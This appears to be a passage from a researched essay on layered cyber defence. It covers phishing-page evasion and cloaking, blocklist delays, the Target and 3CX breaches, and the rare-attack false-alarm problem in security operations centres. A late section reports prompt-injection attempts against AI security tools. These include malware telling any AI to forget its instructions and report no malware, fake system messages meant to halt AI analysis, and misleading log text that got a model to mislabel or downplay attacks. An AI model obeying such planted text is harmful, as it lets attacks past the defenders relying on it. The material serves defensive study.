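| Evasive pages made by real attackers | 63% | 37% | 1.3 times |
| Typing errors | 85% | 15% | 3.3 times |

The calculation treats the visitor as the last layer:

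*victims = visits attempted × P(page gets past the detectors) × P(visitor is fooled)*

Suppose an unaltered page gets past the detectors 20% of the time and, as a result, fools 9.8% of the people who try to visit it. If adding typing errors raises the first figure to 50%, the attack would look like a great success in a test of the detectors alone, but the page would fool only 7.5% of people. Against a detector that misses only 2% of unaltered pages, as the researchers' own did, the errors would help the attacker once about 7% of altered pages got past it.

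People's comments suggest why typing errors made the phishing pages so much easier to recognise. Of the 93 comments analysed on pages with typing errors, 74% mentioned the errors. Only 8% of comments on the pages with visible passwords mentioned the password box, and only 4% of comments on the pages with new backgrounds mentioned the background. Visitors can overlook a large visual change that fools a detector, but a single misspelt word may show them that the page is fake.

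The result for real attackers' pages is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues describe them as pages that bypassed the commercial detector, although the detector had only marked them as uncertain. The attackers' pages also dated from 2022 and imitated eight of the 15 brands, while the unaltered pages came from a collection published in 2018 and covered all 15. Some of the difference between 63% and 51% may be due to the choice of pages rather than the attackers' alterations.

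Participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than somebody hurrying through their email, but they couldn't see the pages' web addresses, and seeing them might have helped some people. Participants also judged 12% to 14% of the genuine pages to be phishing, a false-positive rate that would be unacceptable in a browser. People who often visited a brand's real site were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name, perhaps because they were overconfident.

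### Victims before the warning

A visitor who recognises a phishing page protects only themselves unless they report it. Browsers protect other visitors by checking blocklists of known phishing addresses and showing a warning in place of a listed page. The most widely used list, Google Safe Browsing, covers Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Because a mistaken entry would block a legitimate site, operators normally verify a page before listing it, and people can fall for the page in the meantime.

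Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured this delay by counting victims. They worked with a large financial company whose brand phishers often imitated. Many fake pages loaded images from the company's servers or sent victims to its real site afterwards, so the company could detect the visits. In the year to September 2019, it recorded 4.8 million visits by people it could identify as customers.

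On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before anti-phishing organisations detected the page, and the last arrived about 12 hours after detection. Of the customers whose accounts attackers later compromised, 63% had visited before detection. Browser warnings then took effect gradually. The pages were still 72% as effective as before one hour after detection, and 44% after two hours. Their effectiveness took about seven hours to fall below 10%.

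If 10,000 of the company's customers visited phishing pages, 742 would later suffer a fraudulent transaction at the 7.42% rate found in the study. If the visits of those 742 followed the average pattern, about 465 would arrive before the page was detected and 277 after. Warnings shown in every browser from the moment of detection could therefore protect at most 277 of them.

The 465 arrive at a rate of about 53 an hour. If the attacker delays detection by two hours and visits continue at the same rate, up to 106 more customers will lose money, an increase of 14%.

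Counting pages can therefore give a very different result from counting people. If defenders eventually blocked every page, the evasion rate counted in pages would be 0%, but the attackers would still have kept almost two-thirds of their victims.

Averages also hide the most damaging attacks. The largest 10% of attacks received 89% of the customers' visits, and one campaign lasted 259 days. The researchers reported several of the big campaigns, but by the time blocklists had added the addresses, the attackers had moved their pages to new addresses on the same servers. Users' first reports were also slow, arriving an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign had started sending emails.

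The study covers a single brand and only 39% of the websites known to imitate it. It could not include pages that never contacted the company's servers, and the victims of those pages may have followed a different pattern.

### Hiding the page from the classifier

Blocklist operators find most phishing pages with crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically. Phishers respond with cloaking, which shows the fake login page to likely victims and an error message or harmless page to a crawler. The classifier may then be right about everything it sees and still never see the phishing page:

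*share of pages blocked = P(crawler sees the page) × P(classifier recognises it, once seen)*

If cloaking hides 60% of phishing pages from a classifier that detects 98% of the pages that reach it, the classifier will block about 39% of all phishing pages, and a perfect one would block 40%. An attacker who can hide a page therefore has little reason to study the model.

Cloaking is common because phishers can get it ready-made. Many build their sites from phishing kits, packages that contain everything needed for a fake site. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 46% blocked internet addresses belonging to groups such as search engines, security companies and universities, while 22% made no attempt at evasion. An earlier study cited in *PhishParrot* (2025) found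 cloaking in 97% of 2,933 kits. The samples differ, and Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that the most sophisticated kits may have escaped their collection. They also found that 126 kits used almost the same list of blocked addresses, which could help defenders recognise sites built from those kits.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019), in *PhishFarm*, tested cloaking with 2,380 harmless imitation phishing sites, using six filters based on real phishing kits to control who could see the pages. They reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations. Cloaking reduced the likelihood of blocklisting by more than 55% on average and delayed it by about two hours. The team also found that the blocklists weren't working properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Google's mobile protection improved greatly after they reported the problem.

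The follow-up study *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) deployed another 2,862 test sites over nine months. Google's list took about an hour to block plain phishing pages and up to 2 hours and 58 minutes to block pages with common forms of evasion. The researchers estimate that a delay this long can bring an attacker up to 20% more victims. Google's list never blocked some pages that revealed the fake login only after the visitor interacted with them.

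Better reports can partly make up for what a crawler misses. When the team reported only the addresses of a set of test pages, Google's list blocked 20% of them. When the team used a Chrome reporting tool that can include evidence such as a screenshot, it blocked 91%, although blocking typically took about ten hours. *PhishLang* (2024) found that even ordinary reports can help. Google's list initially covered 35% of the pages that used scripts to evade detection, and 73% after the researchers reported the ones it missed.

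The *PhishTime* tests also showed how much browsers can depend on other companies. In September 2019, Google's list included only 65% of the plain phishing pages, compared with at least 98% in the other rounds. The team traced much of the drop to PayPal, whose brand appeared on the test pages. PayPal's crawler had stopped visiting most of the sites the team reported, so fewer of them reached Google's list. PayPal later fixed the problem. No attacker caused this failure, and a test of Google's classifier alone would not have revealed it.

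### Newer measurements of the delay

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, checking them every half hour. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. Half of the sites went offline within 5.5 hours. Google's list included only 18% of the sites. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, but some entries came so late that the average was 4.5 days.

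The team concludes that 84% of sites were down before Google detected them, but part of its analysis compares the sites' lifetimes with Google's average detection time of 4.5 days. Half of the detections took less than six hours, so the 84% figure may make Google's typical response look slower than it was.

The 18% may also understate the protection Chrome users had, because Lee and colleagues checked a downloadable version of the list. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* explains that Chrome used to rely on a list stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes, but now checks addresses in real time. Google made the change because it found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes.

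Ten minutes is far shorter than the 5.5 hours in the study, but the two figures probably describe different sites. Google counts malicious sites of every kind, and a site that disappears within minutes may never reach the working group's collection. The figures also depend on when the count starts. Lee and colleagues' data begin once somebody has reported the site, so they miss its first victims. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median delay of 16.3 days for domains that attackers registered themselves, but it counts from registration, and a domain may stand unused for days before the attack begins.

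### Checking the page on the visitor's device

A classifier inside the browser can get around cloaking because it examines the page the visitor sees. Chrome has had one for years, and *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) followed its development for three years. If the classifier gives a page a high enough score, Chrome warns the visitor and reports the page to Google, whose servers check it themselves before adding the address to the list that protects other users.

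The classifier detected only 14% of phishing sites in the evaluation and consistently missed pages without a login form. In April 2023, Chrome blocked 10% of uncloaked test sites within an hour and 51% within seven days, while cloaked sites remained largely unblocked. The second check may be part of the reason, because Google may have no grounds for adding a flagged page to the list if its servers can't retrieve that page.

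Running a classifier on the visitor's device also gives attackers a copy to experiment on, as happened with Cylance. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that attackers could avoid detection by altering a page's content. The model therefore has to be both well placed and robust, which weakens the argument that other layers make robustness unnecessary.

In May 2025, Google added a small language model to Chrome to detect fake technical-support pages, which try to frighten people into paying for help with computer problems they don't have. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) explains that the model runs on the user's device partly because scam sites may show crawlers a different page from the one users see. Chrome runs the model only when a page shows certain warning signs, and sends the findings to Google only for users who have chosen enhanced protection.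 Google's servers combine those findings with other information about the site and make the final decision. Google published no detection rates with the announcement.

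## When alerts reach an analyst

Chrome can warn a visitor automatically, but many of a company's security alerts go to people first. Large companies run a security operations centre, or pay another firm to run one, where analysts triage alerts from all the company's security tools. The commercial phishing detector sent its analysts only the pages it could not classify confidently. Analysts in a security operations centre also get alerts about attacks the software has correctly recognised, which can still succeed if nobody acts.

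### Target, 2013

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside analyses. Some details are uncertain because Target had not finished its own investigation when the report was written.

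The criminals apparently got in using login details they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor with access to Target's network. They installed malware on checkout terminals to copy card details, and more malware on a server to send the details out.

| Date | What the attackers did | What the defenders saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered Target's network | – |
| 15–28 November | Tried the card-stealing malware on a few terminals | Around 28 November, Symantec's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server |
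| 30 November | Had infected most terminals; installed the malware for sending data out | FireEye, a malware detection system, raised urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2–3 December | Updated that malware twice and began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts |
| 12 December | Were still collecting data | The Department of Justice told Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Lost their access | Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware |

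FireEye reportedly detected every installation of the malware that sent the data out, and decoded the addresses of the servers that would receive it. FireEye's component evasion rate for that malware was 0%, yet the attackers still stole the data. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic add in *99% False Positives* (2022) that Target's analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and told colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target had about two days after the first alerts to respond before any data went out. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) also places the second round of alerts before the theft, but the committee's timeline puts that round and the first transfer on the same day.

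FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary". The committee thinks the staff may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but doesn't say how many other alerts they received. Other people could also have stopped the attack. The contractor reportedly relied on free antivirus software that didn't check files in real time, and Target seems to have done too little to separate its payment systems from the rest of its network.

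### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes phone software for more than 600,000 businesses. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the security firm Mandiant traced the attack on 3CX to an employee who installed an infected software package in 2022. The attackers later got malicious code into 3CX's own desktop app, which customers received as a normal update. Huntress, a security company, found the malicious program on its customers' machines, and the program had a 3CX digital signature dated 13 March 2023.

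On 22 March, SentinelOne saw a spike in behavioural detections of the 3CX app. SentinelOne says its product stopped the infected installers from running and quarantined them by default. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. According to ReversingLabs, customers wondered for several days whether the alerts were false positives. Ullrich (2023), in *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software*, writes that 3CX at first dismissed the alerts as a false alarm.

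The security company CrowdStrike published a warning on 29 March, a week after the first posts on 3CX's forum. 3CX says third-party reports that same day led it to investigate and hire Mandiant. Unlike the customers, CrowdStrike had evidence that the app's communications used the same structure and encryption key as a campaign from earlier that month, which it had attributed to a North Korean group.

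Behaviour monitoring was the layer that detected the compromised 3CX app. A reputation check would probably have passed the app, because its real maker had signed it and thousands of companies already used it. But Fortinet, another security vendor, reports that many organisations interpreted the detections as false positives and added exceptions to their antivirus and EDR products. These manual overrides can silence later alerts as well as the ones that prompted them. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* advised customers of every security product not to add exceptions for the most serious kinds of 3CX alert.

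Asking 3CX was a sensible way to check the alerts, but its opinion was not independent evidence, because the company didn't yet know that its software contained the malware. None of the vendors says how many customers made exceptions or how many of those customers suffered further damage.

Even defenders who were sure of the threat hesitated to respond automatically. Huntress sent its customers 2,783 incident reports but decided not to disconnect the affected computers, in case that cut off the customers' phones. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business. 3CX now has a forum board, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can report detections and staff follow them up.

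### Why a real alert looks like a false one

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* provides realistic detection and false-alarm rates for an example. Microsoft tested Project Ire, an AI system that analyses software, on public collections of Windows drivers, programs that usually let Windows control hardware. It caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones.

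Suppose a detector with those rates examines 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 83 of the malicious files and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, is

*83 ÷ (83 + 1,998) ≈ 4%*

In Microsoft's test, precision was 98% because roughly half the drivers were malicious. For half the alerts in the example to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless file in 1,200.

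Successful attacks can be far rarer than one in 1,000. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied the security operations centre of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, which collected 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day. There were 11 successful attacks in that period, so there were more than 10 million alerts for each one. The other alerts weren't necessarily wrong, since some may have reported failed attacks, and one successful attack can cause many alerts. The data end in 2022, but they come from a university rather than a company that sells software for handling alerts.

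Investigating a real attack also takes a lot of work. Yang (2024) reports that it usually occupied more than one analyst and that understanding what had happened took 53 days on average.

#### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts divided 100,000 alerts equally and spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, they would have less than six seconds for each alert. In practice, software first combines related alerts into fewer alarms.

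The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. The interviews suggest that most of these are what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. For example, one rule looked for words that attackers use to delete part of a database. It raised an alarm every time one customer sold a particular product, apparently a folding table, because the product's name contained the same words.

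A more sensitive or better-trained detector wouldn't necessarily remove benign triggers, because an analyst has to know the company to recognise them. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may also help explain why an earlier study found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem. Two-thirds of the interviewees worked for British organisations, and the researchers recruited them through senior managers, so the interviewees' estimates may not hold elsewhere.

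The 3CX alerts would have looked like benign triggers to a customer. The customer had deliberately installed the program from a known supplier, and it had just been updated, which often changes how a program behaves. An analyst would normally be right to treat such an alert as harmless.

### Files that automated tools could not classify

Project Ire is meant to take over some of analysts' slowest work. It takes a file apart with the same kinds of tools that human experts use, records the evidence for each conclusion and decides whether the file is malicious. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for an expert.

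| Test | Malicious files caught (recall) | Flagged files that were malicious (precision) | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 83% | 98% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 26% | 89% | 4% |

The fall in recall from 83% to 26% fits the pattern in the behavioural tests, where items that earlier layers couldn't settle were also harder for later layers. But the two tests used different kinds of file, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

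The value of Project Ire's 26% detection rate depends on what happens to the files it labels harmless. Microsoft's rounded figures imply that a little over half of the hard files, about 2,200, were malicious. Project Ire would have caught around 570 of them, with about 70 false alarms. About half of the files it labeled harmless would have been malware. If experts still examine those files, the system saves them some work and does little damage. If they don't, about 1,600 malicious files get through.

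Microsoft said it would use the Project Ire prototype within its Defender organisation, but did not say whether a "harmless" verdict would end the analysis. One of Project Ire's reports was strong enough to justify automatically blocking a piece of malware from an advanced hacking group. Microsoft says none of its human or automated analysts had produced such a report before.

### Language models that sort alerts

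Most alerts need a quicker decision on whether to close them or pass them to a more senior analyst. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested language models on this decision. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network and gave the models 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The models could search the records surrounding each alert before deciding.

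The team compared five common ways of organising the model's work. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. Three habits contributed to this:

- The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches for surrounding activity found no records.
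- Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. In another, it corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- The models did about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it in a separate context, and a third weighs the evidence or asks for more. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

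The test was easier than these figures suggest, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The models weren't given this information, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 3.1% may not hold on a network where the same rules also fire on harmless activity.

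Missing 40% of the alerts also doesn't mean missing 40% of attacks. The recorded attack caused 225 alerts in the sample, and a skilled analyst might have discovered it from just one. An attack that caused only one or two alerts would be much easier to miss.

### Text written for the model to read

An attacker can also try to influence the model directly, because malware and network logs contain text that the attacker chose. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt, an unfinished piece of malware uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a message telling any AI that analysed it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the file on two OpenAI models, and both carried on with their analysis.

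A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later. In *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), SentinelLABS describes Mac malware that it links with high confidence to North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks, formatted like the internal messages of an AI analysis tool. They seem designed to make the tool abandon its analysis rather than call the file harmless. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether they work.

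When altered malware causes an analysis to fail, the effect depends on how the pipeline handles the failure. SLIFER, for example, treated files it failed to analyze as benign, which let some altered malware through. If a pipeline instead sent every failed analysis to an analyst, this malware would get more attention than it otherwise would have.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works in security logs. They generated artificial log entries for attacks, added misleading text to each, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the success rate of the best of four kinds of text across 120 malicious entries.

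| The model's task | No defences | Answers restricted to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 20% |

Crude orders to ignore previous instructions, like the one Check Point Research found, never got a malicious entry labelled benign. False claims of authority worked best against labelling, and text that imitated the system's own output worked best against summaries. The average success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with restricted answers.

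These rates come from one old model and artificial logs, and a current model might resist the same text much better. But the attacks were also simple, and Pandey and Bhujang didn't let the attacker see the results and try again. In the experiments on other detectors, being able to do so helped attackers considerably.

The successful summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, and they rarely called the entry benign outright. An analyst who read only the summary would have had nothing to disagree with, although the experiment didn't test how people responded.

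### When a person adds a separate check

In a pipeline where any layer can block an item, each extra layer is another chance to stop an attack. Alerts work the other way round, because every step has to succeed before anybody responds:

*share of attacks acted on = P(tool raises an alert) × P(AI passes it on) × P(analyst acts on it)*

Each probability applies only to attacks that reached that step, as with conditional evasion rates. The company responds to 43% of attacks if a tool raises an alert for 90% of them, the AI passes on 60% of those alerts, and analysts act on 80% of what they receive. If the AI passes on 97%, the company responds to 70% of attacks. Without the AI, it would respond to 72%, but only if analysts could still act on 80% of real alerts while sorting through all the false ones themselves.

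An analyst can't correct the first factor by reading alerts, however skilled they are, because an attack the tool misses produces no alert. To find it, they would have to search the company's records without waiting for an alert. Some teams do this, but Alahmadi and colleagues note that sorting false positives takes up time analysts could spend searching.

An analyst adds most when they have information that the tool lacks. One interviewee's team saw a surge of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that it came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. They couldn't have learned this from the alert alone. In the 3CX case, CrowdStrike's comparison with an earlier campaign also added outside information, but it pointed to a real attack.

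An analyst who works only from the tool's description will tend to repeat the tool's mistakes. Kersten (2023) describes outsourced centres where the first analyst, if there is one, follows a fixed procedure for each type of alert, which adds delay but hardly any judgement. The experiments by Tsegai and colleagues suggest the same problem. A second look at the same material did more harm than good, while a separate challenge that could demand new evidence helped. However, these experiments tested language models, and people may be better at noticing that something is missing.

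Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific log fields behind any "benign" judgement, and that its output serve only as advice for serious alerts. An analyst can then compare the model's claim with the original record. This check takes longer than reading a summary, so a team can do it for only some alerts.

Analysts can also check a random sample of the alerts the AI has closed. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, about 8% of the alerts that the best of the five common approaches closed were related to the attack. A random sample of 50 would have included about four of them, enough to show the AI was making serious mistakes. At the supercomputing centre, where successful attacks were millions of times rarer than alerts, a sample of 50 would almost certainly have contained nothing from a successful attack. Analysts there would learn more by adding records of known attacks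 to the stream and counting how many the AI closed.
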